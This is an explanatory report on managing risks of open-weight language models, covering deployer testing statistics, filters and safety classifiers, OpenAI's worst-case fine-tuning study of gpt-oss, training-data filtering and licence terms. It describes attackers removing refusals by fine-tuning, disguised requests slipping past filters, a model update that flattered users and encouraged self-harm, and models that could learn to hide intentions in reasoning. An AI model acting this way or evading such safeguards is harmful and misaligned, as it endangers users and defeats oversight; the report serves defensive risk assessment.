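The insurer's customers will use a system that combines the model with the insurer's instructions, its policy documents, perhaps a filter, and a way to reach a human agent. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report on a 2024 workshop, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang argue that examining models alone cannot fully address safety, because people build them into systems and use those systems in particular settings.

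The system can be safer or less safe than the model. A filter may catch answers that the model should have refused. But fine-tuning on old customer emails could weaken the model's refusals, and an outdated policy document could make a reliable model give wrong answers. The insurer therefore has to test the same compressed copy, instructions and documents that it will deploy.

Derczynski and colleagues prefer people to do the probing. They suggest rewording prompts, changing the model's settings, running the same prompt several times, and hiding a request inside a poem or data file. Testers should record how many attempts they made and which ones did and did not produce a harmful answer. NIST also suggests involving end users and including crisis situations, which for the insurer could mean a customer writing from a flooded house.

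### What a clean test can establish

If testers send the finished service 300 harmful requests and it handles every one correctly, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A service that failed on 1% of such requests would have a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of handling all 300 correctly. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be even lower.

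After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure probability satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is roughly 3/n.

At 1,000 harmful requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 10 failures a day, or more than 3,600 a year. The true number may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The table gives the effort required for tighter bounds, assuming a tester takes two minutes to send each request and judge the answer.

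| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible | Testers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1,000 hours |

Even one failure changes the result. With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 16 failures a day.

A fairly poor system can also pass by luck. A service that fails on 0.5% of harmful requests, or five a day, has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A team that made no real improvement and kept repeating the test would get a clean result within five attempts about 72% of the time. The insurer should therefore count every round of testing and use new prompts after each repair, because the old prompts may only show that the team fixed those particular failures.

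The calculation assumes the trials are independent and resemble the requests customers will send. Three hundred rewordings of ten ideas provide much less evidence than 300 requests drawn at random from real messages. Adversarial testing, which looks for the prompts most likely to cause a failure, is good at finding weaknesses but does not give the failure rate in everyday use. The insurer needs both kinds of test and should report the results separately. A random sample is also of little use for estimating the risk from a determined fraudster, who can keep trying until something works and then share the wording.

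The calculation also assumes that someone recognises each failure. Software could judge the answers faster than people, but Derczynski and colleagues warn that automated classifiers miss some harmful content, go out of date as language changes, and often work only in languages with plenty of data. If software missed one failure in five, 300 trials with no detected failures would leave an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate.

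Ordinary questions may be a bigger problem than harmful requests. The service will receive 199,000 other messages a day. Even if it answered 300 typical ones correctly, the same calculation would allow for almost 2,000 wrong answers a day, which is about as many as the insurer's 1% limit for ordinary answers permits. A risk assessment that covered only misuse would miss these errors.

### Deciding, recording and repeating

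The insurer set a limit of one failure a day, where a failure means the service helps with a false claim. After 300 trials without a failure, the insurer cannot show that it meets that limit. It could run 3,000 trials, or first open the service to 1% of its customers, who would send about 10 harmful requests a day. Even a 1% failure rate would then mean one failure every ten days. The limited launch would also provide real messages for the next test, but staff would have to read enough of them to notice failures. If neither option were acceptable, the insurer could restrict the service to a fixed set of topics or not launch it.

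Derczynski and colleagues caution that people can treat a documentation standard as a box-ticking exercise, and that listing risks should not replace work to reduce them.

The record should allow another person to repeat the assessment. Derczynski and colleagues include the date, the model version and settings, the assessors' backgrounds, and the results of each test. The insurer would also need to keep its instructions to the model, the policy documents it used, and the reasons for the decision. A deployer of an open-weight model can keep the exact weights it tested, whereas a company that uses a model through a developer's service may find that the developer has replaced it.

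However, the insurer can invalidate its own assessment by changing the system prompt, switching to a newer version or a more compressed copy of the model, or launching in another language. Partnership on AI tells developers to renew their reviews after significant updates, such as a connection to live databases. The same reasoning would apply if the insurer gave the chat service access to claims records, because the service could then leak customer data.

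The deployer needs to do some reassessment even when it changes nothing, since customers find new ways to use a service and attackers find new tricks. NIST's 2024 guide recommends regular adversarial testing and continuous monitoring of third-party AI systems. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

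### Facts that only the developer has

The insurer can test how the system behaves, but it cannot reconstruct how the developer made and tested the model. NIST notes that risks are harder to estimate without visibility into the training data. For example, if the training data contained a public benchmark's questions, a high score could reflect memorization more than ability. If the data contained people's private details, the insurer could try to extract them but could never be sure it had found them all.

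In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind gives deployers some information about the training data and leaves some out. It describes the data by broad type (web documents, code, mathematics and images), states that it filtered out certain personal information, and gives a cutoff of January 2025. The insurer can use the cutoff immediately, because the model will lack information about later changes in insurance law unless someone supplies it.

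Google DeepMind reports that safety tests without filters found "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but the model card does not give a failure rate or the number of trials. "Minimal" could mean one failure in a thousand or one in fifty, which for the insurer would mean 1 or 20 failures a day if its own system added no protection. The insurer also cannot tell whether any of the tests involved insurance fraud. Google DeepMind's examples of content it tried to prevent include hate speech and dangerous content, but not fraud.

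Partnership on AI asks developers to publish their test methods, criteria, results and known gaps. If a developer doesn't, the insurer has to spend part of its budget rediscovering failures that the developer may already know about, instead of concentrating on the gaps. Extra testing can replace some of the missing results, but it cannot show what was in the training data.

The deployer can look for information elsewhere. NIST suggests checking open-source AI tools against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. This takes little effort, but an empty search result may mean only that nobody has reported a problem.

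### Should deployers do the assessment?

The main argument for leaving the assessment to deployers is that they know the context. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict that an insurer will use it to explain flood cover, or know what that insurer's customers tend to misunderstand. The deployer also controls the instructions, the documents and the decision to launch. It can monitor the service once it is running, whereas Srikumar and colleagues note that developers have a limited view of how people use openly released models.

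This is a good argument for having deployers test their own applications, but a much weaker one for having them assess everything. A tendency to give dangerous medical advice, for instance, may appear in thousands of products built on the same model, and it would be wasteful for every deployer to search for it separately. Srikumar and colleagues' table of responsibilities from the workshop gives developers the main role in safety and misuse evaluations and application developers a supporting one. A risk-assessment request without detailed test results reverses that arrangement, because the deployer has to start almost from scratch.

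Small deployers are the least able to carry out a risk assessment. An insurer with 200,000 messages a day can afford 100 hours of testing and probably employs lawyers and statisticians. A two-person company that builds a chat service for local letting agents may have neither the time nor the skills. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that safety measures for particular uses can be expensive for smaller organisations. Derczynski and colleagues make the same point about manual testing, and add that repeatedly reading harmful output can distress the assessors. They hope that sharing RiskCards will spread the cost, but a small company that gets ideas for tests from a shared card must still run them itself.

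The deployer also has a conflict of interest, since it usually wants to launch. For a similar reason, Derczynski and colleagues recommend separating the assessor from the organisation that provides the model. An outside assessor would help the insurer, at extra cost, but the developers do not mention one in their requests.

Nobody checks the result either, so outsiders can't tell a careful assessment from none at all. But the US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in customer service. It covers permitted uses, risk classification, outside suppliers, testing, documentation and internal audit, so a bank has a reason to keep an assessment that an examiner can read. Some other deployers also have legal duties to assess their systems, but the model card doesn't create those duties.

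After something goes wrong, a deployer can report it to the public AI Incident Database, as Srikumar and colleagues recommend, or add a new example to the RiskCards collection. Both are voluntary, and published examples can also help people who want to misuse a model. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on handling incidents with AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" or SI. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

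Little is known about how often deployers assess open models before using them. Chae and colleagues counted what developers publish, which does not show what deployers do with it. Developers cannot easily count assessments either, because they cannot see most deployments.

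## Which deployment safeguards come with open-weight models, and how far can they be relied on?

An open-weight model usually comes with two safeguards in its weights, because the developer has filtered the training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. The deployer has to add everything else, such as filters, limits on the model's actions, logs and human review. Some developers publish separate safety models that can serve as filters, but downloading the main model does not install them.

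These safeguards can prevent much of the harm in a service if its operator wants them to work, but operators can also leave out the filters and retrain the model.

### Safeguards inside and around the weights

| Safeguard | How it works | Who has to act | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model never sees some material | Developer, before training | Yes, though later training can add the material |
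| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | Developer, before release | Yes in an exact copy, but a derivative may lose them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions precede each conversation | Deployer | No |
| Input and output classifiers | A second program checks requests or answers | Deployer | No |
| Limits on tools | The surrounding software blocks certain actions | Deployer | No |
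| Logging and human review | People read records or approve answers | Deployer | No |

Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data before they train a model. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind filtered out child sexual abuse material at several stages. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

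Developers add refusals by training the model to decline harmful requests. How well this works depends heavily on the request. In OpenAI's standard test, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to requests for help with non-violent illegal acts. In a harder test, with longer conversations closer to real use, 31% of its answers in the same category were unsafe. Later training can remove a model's refusals, even unintentionally.

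A system prompt is the easiest safeguard for a deployer to add. The insurer could write, "Discuss only our policies and claims." OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow such instructions over anything a user types, but users can sometimes override them. When testers tried to make gpt-oss-120b break a rule in its system prompt, it followed the rule 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a model OpenAI offers only through its own service. OpenAI warns that a system prompt may therefore give deployers less protection with gpt-oss than it gives OpenAI with o4-mini.

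Limits on tools are more dependable because they work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. For example, if the insurer has set the permissions correctly, its service can't open customer records however a user words the request.

Logs help the insurer find failures after they happen, if someone reads them. With gpt-oss, the deployer can also log the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI chose not to train this reasoning to look acceptable, because a model trained that way could learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The reasoning can therefore contain false or offensive text that customers shouldn't see unfiltered.

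Repairs also depend on the deployer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's own computers. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. With gpt-oss, each deployer would have to hear about such a fault and install a corrected copy.

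### Safety models that developers release

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Developers traditionally train one on thousands of labelled examples. It is never given the written rules, so it has to be retrained when they change.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 in October 2025 to avoid that retraining. The deployer supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The insurer could write a policy that forbids advice on staging a burglary but allows an explanation of what evidence a burglary claim needs. If the model kept blocking honest customers, the insurer could read the reasoning and reword the policy the same day. The insurer would also decide whether to block a flagged answer, send it to a person or ignore the warning.

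Google, IBM, Alibaba and Meta have released their own safety models. The table draws partly on a list of such models in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper.

| Safety model | Developer | Size in billions of weights | Rules it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 | A policy written by the deployer |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 | Google's set policies, for text |
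| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | 4 | Descriptions of forbidden images |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 8 (version 3.3) | Built-in criteria and the deployer's own |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Fixed categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | Fixed categories |

Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page says that deployers can fine-tune the ShieldGemma models for their own purposes. The latest version of Granite Guardian is 4.1, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. IBM says the Granite Guardian models can also check for attempts to trick the model and for false statements in answers that draw on retrieved documents. The second check could help the insurer catch wrong answers about cover.

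Filter rules written in plain language are easy to change, but rewording them can change the filter's results. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the user describes the rules, so a deployer who edits the wording should test the filter again. The card also applies Google's list of prohibited uses to the safety model. A deployer who uses Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 with ShieldGemma 2 may therefore face more restrictions on the filter than on Gemma 4.

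### Measured error rates

A classifier can miss harmful text or flag harmless text, and a stricter setting usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Many recent measurements come from teams presenting their own classifier, who had a reason to choose tests on which it did well. Papers by such teams include *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), *RealGuard* (2026), *Semalith v1.4* (2026) and *BraveGuard* (2026).

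| Classifier | What it had to judge | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, input version | Users' requests | 9.5% | 4.3% | *HaloGuard 2.0* |
| Llama Guard 4 | Three robustness sets | 16%, 38% and 69% | 24%, 7% and 5% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | The same three sets | 16%, 10% and 48% | 11%, 9% and under 1% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
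| Llama Guard 4 | Models' answers | 47% | Not given | *RealGuard* |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 532 harmless items | Not applicable | 55% | *Semalith v1.4* |
| Qwen3Guard | Actions of agents that operate a computer | 84% | Not given | *BraveGuard* |

Llama Guard 4 missed 16% of the harmful items in one set and 69% in another within a single benchmark run, which shows how much an error rate depends on the test. The 55% for Granite Guardian may be less alarming than it looks, even for an insurer. *Semalith v1.4* describes the items as financial content, but Semalith itself flagged 47% of them, so they were probably unusually hard to classify. The Qwen3Guard figure suggests that a filter for conversations may work poorly on actions, which is another reason for deployers to limit an agent's tools.

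Other comparisons report only an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists an average of 80.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and between 62 and 66 for the two larger ShieldGemma models. *RealGuard* gives the largest Qwen3Guard 81.3 in its strict mode and 79.1 in its loose mode, against 64.4 for Llama Guard 4. The two papers used different mixes of tests, so scores are comparable only within each paper. The insurer also can't work out from an F1 score how many customers the filter would wrongly block.

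OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because the model had to judge a text correctly under several policies at once to be counted as correct. For example, a model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would score about 47%. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run on every message.

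### What a filter would do for the insurer

Suppose the model complies with 10% of the 1,000 harmful requests among the insurer's 200,000 daily messages, producing 100 harmful answers a day. A filter that catches 90% of those answers blocks 90 and lets 10 through. The 10% compliance rate is invented, but it lies between the 0% and 31% that OpenAI measured for gpt-oss-120b on non-violent illegal acts.

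If the filter also has a 2% false-positive rate, it wrongly blocks about 4,000 of the other 199,900 answers each day, and only about one in 45 blocked answers is harmful. About 92% of the alarms raised by HaloGuard's input version on its benchmarks were correct, but benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful text than the messages an insurer receives. With HaloGuard's error rates, the insurer's filter would let through about 10 harmful answers and block about 8,600 harmless ones.

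The calculation multiplies 1,000 requests by a 10% chance that the model complies and a 10% chance that the filter misses the result. This assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no worse at catching the answers the model wrongly gives than at catching harmful answers in general. In practice, a request disguised to get past the model may also help the answer get past the filter. Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful answers respond to disguised requests, and that the filter catches only half of those but 95% of the other 60. Customers then receive 23 harmful answers instead of the 10 calculated.

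A model and its filter may be more likely to fail in the same cases when they have a common origin. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so the two could share some weaknesses. A filter from another developer might help, and so might one that reads only the answer, since a disguised request can still produce an openly harmful reply. The insurer can check for such shared failures by running the filter on harmful answers that its own model gave during testing.

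The insurer allowed at most one failure a day for help with false claims, and 10 harmful answers may well exceed that limit. The insurer could add a second filter. Each ordinary filter in the table is assumed to catch 90% of harmful answers, flag 2% of harmless ones, and fail independently of the model and the other filter. The sensitive first filter in the last row is assumed to catch 99% and flag 10%.

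| Arrangement | Harmful answers delivered per day | Harmless answers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 |
| One filter | 10 | 4,000 |
| Two filters, either of which can block | 1 | 7,900 |
| Two filters that must agree | 19 | 80 |
| A sensitive first filter, then an ordinary one on whatever it flags | 11 | 400 |

The last arrangement resembles one that OpenAI uses internally for areas such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model examines only what was flagged. In the insurer's case, the slower model would read about 20,000 answers a day instead of 200,000. This can still require a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total.

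People could also check the answers that a single filter flags before the service blocks them. At one minute each, checking the roughly 4,100 answers flagged each day would take 68 hours, or about nine full-time staff, and customers would have to wait. The insurer might reserve human review for messages about suicide and let software handle the rest.

### OpenAI's release test for gpt-oss

All of these measures depend on the deployer wanting to use them. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with the model can trivially disable external filters, and note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know what it could do without any safeguards.

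Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out whether a skilled attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would advance what existing open models could do. In biology, OpenAI's threshold for "High" is giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They objected that other developers usually tested how often the released version refused, although an attacker would modify it.

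The researchers played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training software, they made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI released neither version. The researchers compared them with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High".

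In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and below it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. On most of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, at least one existing open model scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the specially trained version scored three points below o3 on professional-level contest problems, and no model completed a simulated network attack unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field.

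OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill from unpublished procedures, updated its virology test, and reported refusals separately from genuine failures. It rejected three urgent recommendations:

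- **Use stronger supporting software in all the tests.** The reviewers wanted the model to make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- **Drop a published test of laboratory procedures from the risk criteria.** The reviewers thought it covered real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI replied that it still provided a safety signal that no other test did.
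- **Measure how far open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals.** OpenAI said closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

OpenAI does not explain why it left out the other eight recommendations.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss special training but compared it with unmodified versions of other open models. This was cautious, because it made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They were less cautious about the absolute level of risk. They acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

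The result also applies only to August 2025, because people can combine the same weights with newer tools and training methods. Still, the study gives outsiders much more to examine than a statement that a model refused most harmful prompts.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge so that it has little to reveal if an attacker removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the architecture of one of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last phase of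 training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology related to biological threats, and about as well on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), which was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated material did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. Filtering therefore helps ordinary deployers, who might otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

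The method has a clear weakness, which is that a filtered model could still use an answer contained in a passage the researchers gave it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore look up what it had never learned. The attempts to restore the knowledge lasted only about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded group could continue for much longer. The questions covered harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so they did not measure the ability to make a weapon.

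OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had no such visible effect. OpenAI removed hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way. Half of a very large dataset may still be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic language. They leave open whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

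In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, learned medicine so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, an unfiltered model would have needed about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that restoring the missing ability was harder in larger models.

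In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training rather than only filtering. For a model with one billion weights, relearning that knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the models' apparent durability came from the numerical form of the weights, not from the missing information. Their runs were much shorter than the originals, so they don't show how long the protection would last in a sustained attempt. But they do mean that a developer shouldn't treat data removal as proof that a model will resist retraining. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

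Filtering the training data makes some kinds of misuse harder, by an uncertain amount, in fields that a developer can separate from the rest of the data. Insurance fraud can't be separated this way, because a model that can explain what evidence a claim needs can also help someone invent it. An insurer whose service gives 100 harmful answers a day could cut that to about 10 by putting a filter on the model's answers, but a fraudster who downloads the same model can run it without the filter.

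## Can a safety notice bind someone who takes the model under Apache 2.0 or MIT?

A safety notice published alongside an unmodified Apache 2.0 or MIT licence usually does not bind the person who takes the model, because neither licence makes permission to use the model depend on following the notice. The notice could still bind the user as a separate contract, but the developer would have to show that the user had fair notice of the terms and agreed to them. A form that the user accepts before downloading usually meets that test, but a sentence in a model card almost never does.

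### Apache 2.0, clause by clause

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants copyright permission "subject to the terms and conditions of this License". In the text that SPDX publishes, section 1 defines those terms as the ones in sections 1 to 9. A request in a model card or usage policy is outside those sections, so a user who ignores it does not break the licence.

The permission is also irrevocable, so a developer can't impose new conditions on people who already have the model. Anyone who took GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0 before EleutherAI added its full notice kept the permission they had. Harmful use doesn't end anyone's permission either, because the only termination clause covers patent lawsuits.

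The conditions in section 4, such as passing on the licence and marking changed files, apply only to people who redistribute the model or a derivative of it. The insurer in the earlier example runs the model on its own servers and sends its customers answers, not copies of the weights, so these conditions don't apply to it.

Putting a safety request in the NOTICE file would not give it more force, because under section 4(d) of Apache 2.0 the contents of that file "do not modify the License". Attribution notices that later redistributors add cannot modify it either.

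People who change the model have more freedom to set terms. The last paragraph of Apache 2.0's section 4 lets them put "additional or different license terms" on their modifications, or on the derivative as a whole. A company that fine-tuned Pythia-12B could release the result under a licence that required a risk assessment. EleutherAI's original would still be available without that requirement.

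Section 6 of Apache 2.0 does not grant permission to use the developer's trade names or product names, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. The developer could therefore demand a risk assessment before letting the insurer sell its chat service under the developer's brand, but the insurer could avoid the demand by choosing its own name.

Section 7 of Apache 2.0 comes closest to a safety notice, because it makes the user alone responsible for judging whether a use is appropriate. EleutherAI's request for a risk and bias assessment largely restates that section.

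EleutherAI's request adds to the licence by asking for an actual assessment and naming bias as one of its subjects. These additions appear only in the model card, so the licence does not enforce them, and a deployer who decides in one minute that a use is appropriate has not breached section 7.

Section 8 protects the developer if the user's judgement turns out to be wrong. Contributors owe the user no damages, even if someone had warned them that damage was possible, unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or a contributor has agreed in writing to pay. The section covers only claims by the user, not those by the user's customers.

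### MIT's single condition

The MIT licence's only condition is that every copy or substantial portion keeps the copyright and permission notices. Some versions add "(including the next paragraph)", which SPDX treats as optional, to extend the condition to the warranty disclaimer. With or without this phrase, the licence doesn't require copies to keep the warnings in a model card.

The MIT licence defines "Software" to include "associated documentation files". If a model card is one of those files, the user has permission to edit it, including by deleting the warnings.

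The MIT licence has no counterpart to Apache's sentence about the user's responsibility. Readers have to infer that responsibility from the disclaimer, in which the developer does not promise that the software is fit for a particular purpose. Microsoft therefore gives users more information than the licence does when it says that using Phi-2 in production without evaluation is out of scope, but this statement has no more legal force than EleutherAI's request.

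MIT also has no rule like section 4(d) of Apache 2.0 about notices outside the licence. Microsoft fills that gap for Phi-4 by stating that the model card does not modify the licence. The result would probably be the same without that statement, because a user who has permission to act "without restriction" has little reason to read a recommendation as a limit.

### Terms that people click and terms that websites post

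A contract can create duties that a licence leaves out, but only if one party offers terms and the other accepts them, in words or by conduct. Conduct counts as acceptance only if the person knew about the terms (actual notice) or saw enough that a careful person would have looked for them (inquiry notice).

Lawyers divide online terms into two main types. With clickwrap, the user has to click to accept the terms before continuing. With browsewrap, the website only posts the terms, usually behind a link, and treats use of the site as acceptance.

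In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered whether users had agreed to a licence by downloading a free program. Netscape offered the program, SmartDownload, on a page with a "Download" button. The page mentioned the licence only on the next screen down, and users could start the download without scrolling that far. Several users sued, alleging that the program secretly reported their downloads to Netscape, which argued that the licence required them to arbitrate. The court held that a reasonably careful user would not have known about the licence, so clicking the button did not show agreement to it.

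The same users had installed Netscape's browser, which displayed its own licence and would not install until they clicked "Yes". The court accepted that they had agreed to the browser's terms, but held that those terms did not cover SmartDownload. Another user, Michael Fagan, said he had got SmartDownload from a different company's website, where no page mentioned the licence. The court did not hold him to the licence either.

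Netscape had also only asked people to "please review and agree" to the terms. The trial court called this "a mild request" and treated the wording as a further reason not to enforce the licence. The appeals court did not rule on that point. Many risk-assessment requests are worded in much the same way.

The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a more visible link in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014). Kevin Nguyen had ordered two heavily discounted tablets from Barnes & Noble, which cancelled the order the next day. Every page of the shop's website had a "Terms of Use" link, which appeared close to the buttons during checkout. Under those terms, any visit to the site counted as acceptance. Nguyen had never clicked the link, and the court held that a visible link near a button was not enough by itself to bind him to the terms.

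The Ninth Circuit indicated that the outcome might have been different if Nguyen had known about the terms or had been required to acknowledge them. It cited two cases in which companies kept breaking posted terms after receiving a letter about them. In one, the court found a contract, and in the other, the court let the claim go forward. The Ninth Circuit also cited research finding that courts had enforced posted terms against corporations but not against individuals. Most deployers are organisations, and some of their engineers read the model card, so a developer might have a better case against a deployer than Barnes & Noble had against Nguyen.

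However, neither case involved an open-source licence, which makes a notice harder to enforce. A website owner can make its terms a condition of entry, so each visit can signal acceptance. Someone who has a model under Apache 2.0 already has permission to use it, so continuing to use it does not show that they accepted anything more. US law also generally requires an exchange before a promise becomes binding, and a developer who has already given the model away has little left to offer in return.

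### A sentence in a model card

EleutherAI's request in the Pythia card is a weak basis for a contract. It begins with "please", and EleutherAI does not say that using the model counts as agreement. A deployer does not promise to follow the request just by reading it, and many users never open the card.

The firmer wording in the GPT-NeoX-20B card has the same problems. TII's list of out-of-scope uses for Falcon-40B also has them, because TII does not ask the reader to agree to avoid those uses. To make such a request binding, the developer would need a promise from the deployer, for example in a signed support contract that refers to the card.

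### The gpt-oss usage policy

OpenAI states in its usage policy for gpt-oss-20b that people who use the model agree to obey the law. A court could read this as a separate contract, as an extra condition of the licence, or as a reminder that creates no new duty.

**A separate contract.** The wording of the gpt-oss policy resembles a notice in a case that the Ninth Circuit cited. In that case, a court enforced a website's terms when every page told visitors that they agreed to the terms by using the site. But most people who run gpt-oss without opening the policy file are in much the same position as the people who downloaded SmartDownload. A company whose lawyers had read the file would have actual notice, but it could still argue that it used the model under Apache 2.0 and accepted nothing else.

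OpenAI's own descriptions give some support to reading the gpt-oss usage policy as an extra licence condition. On its help page, OpenAI says Apache 2.0 allows broad use "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy", and its model card also mentions the licence and the policy together.

Under this reading, a deployer that broke any applicable law, such as a rule on how long to keep customer records, might lose its copyright permission and infringe by continuing to run the model. The release would also conflict with the Open Source Initiative's position against turning legal restrictions into licence terms.

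The licence file suggests that OpenAI's policy is not part of the licence, because Apache 2.0 defines its terms as sections 1 to 9 and does not mention the policy. Courts also often interpret unclear standard terms against the party that supplied them, and OpenAI both chose the licence and wrote the policy.

The most natural reading is that the policy adds no duty, since users have to obey the law whether or not they agree to. If the insurer mishandled personal data, a regulator could act under privacy law without relying on OpenAI's policy. A binding contract would mainly let OpenAI sue as well, and OpenAI would probably struggle to show that the breach had cost it anything.

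The question would matter more if the policy banned lawful conduct, as parts of Alibaba's policy for its open-source models do. But Alibaba's policy is unlikely to bind someone who downloads Qwen from a page that does not mention it, because that person has even less notice than Netscape's users had.

### A form accepted before download

A form that people must complete before downloading the files works much like the browser licence in *Specht*. If a developer gave the files only to people who ticked a box beside the sentence "I will assess the risks before I deploy this model", each of them would probably have made a binding promise. The developer would have given the files in return, which it had no obligation to provide.

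The promise would bind only the people who made it, or the organisations they had authority to represent. Someone who got an ungated copy elsewhere would be in the same position as Fagan. The developer could ask everyone to promise not to redistribute the model, but that would remove one of the main freedoms the licence grants.

Accepting a host's general terms also differs from accepting the developer's. Netscape's users had agreed to the licence for one Netscape program, but the court refused to apply it to another. Having a Hugging Face account would not by itself bind a user to a policy in a developer's folder, unless Hugging Face's terms required users to follow such policies.

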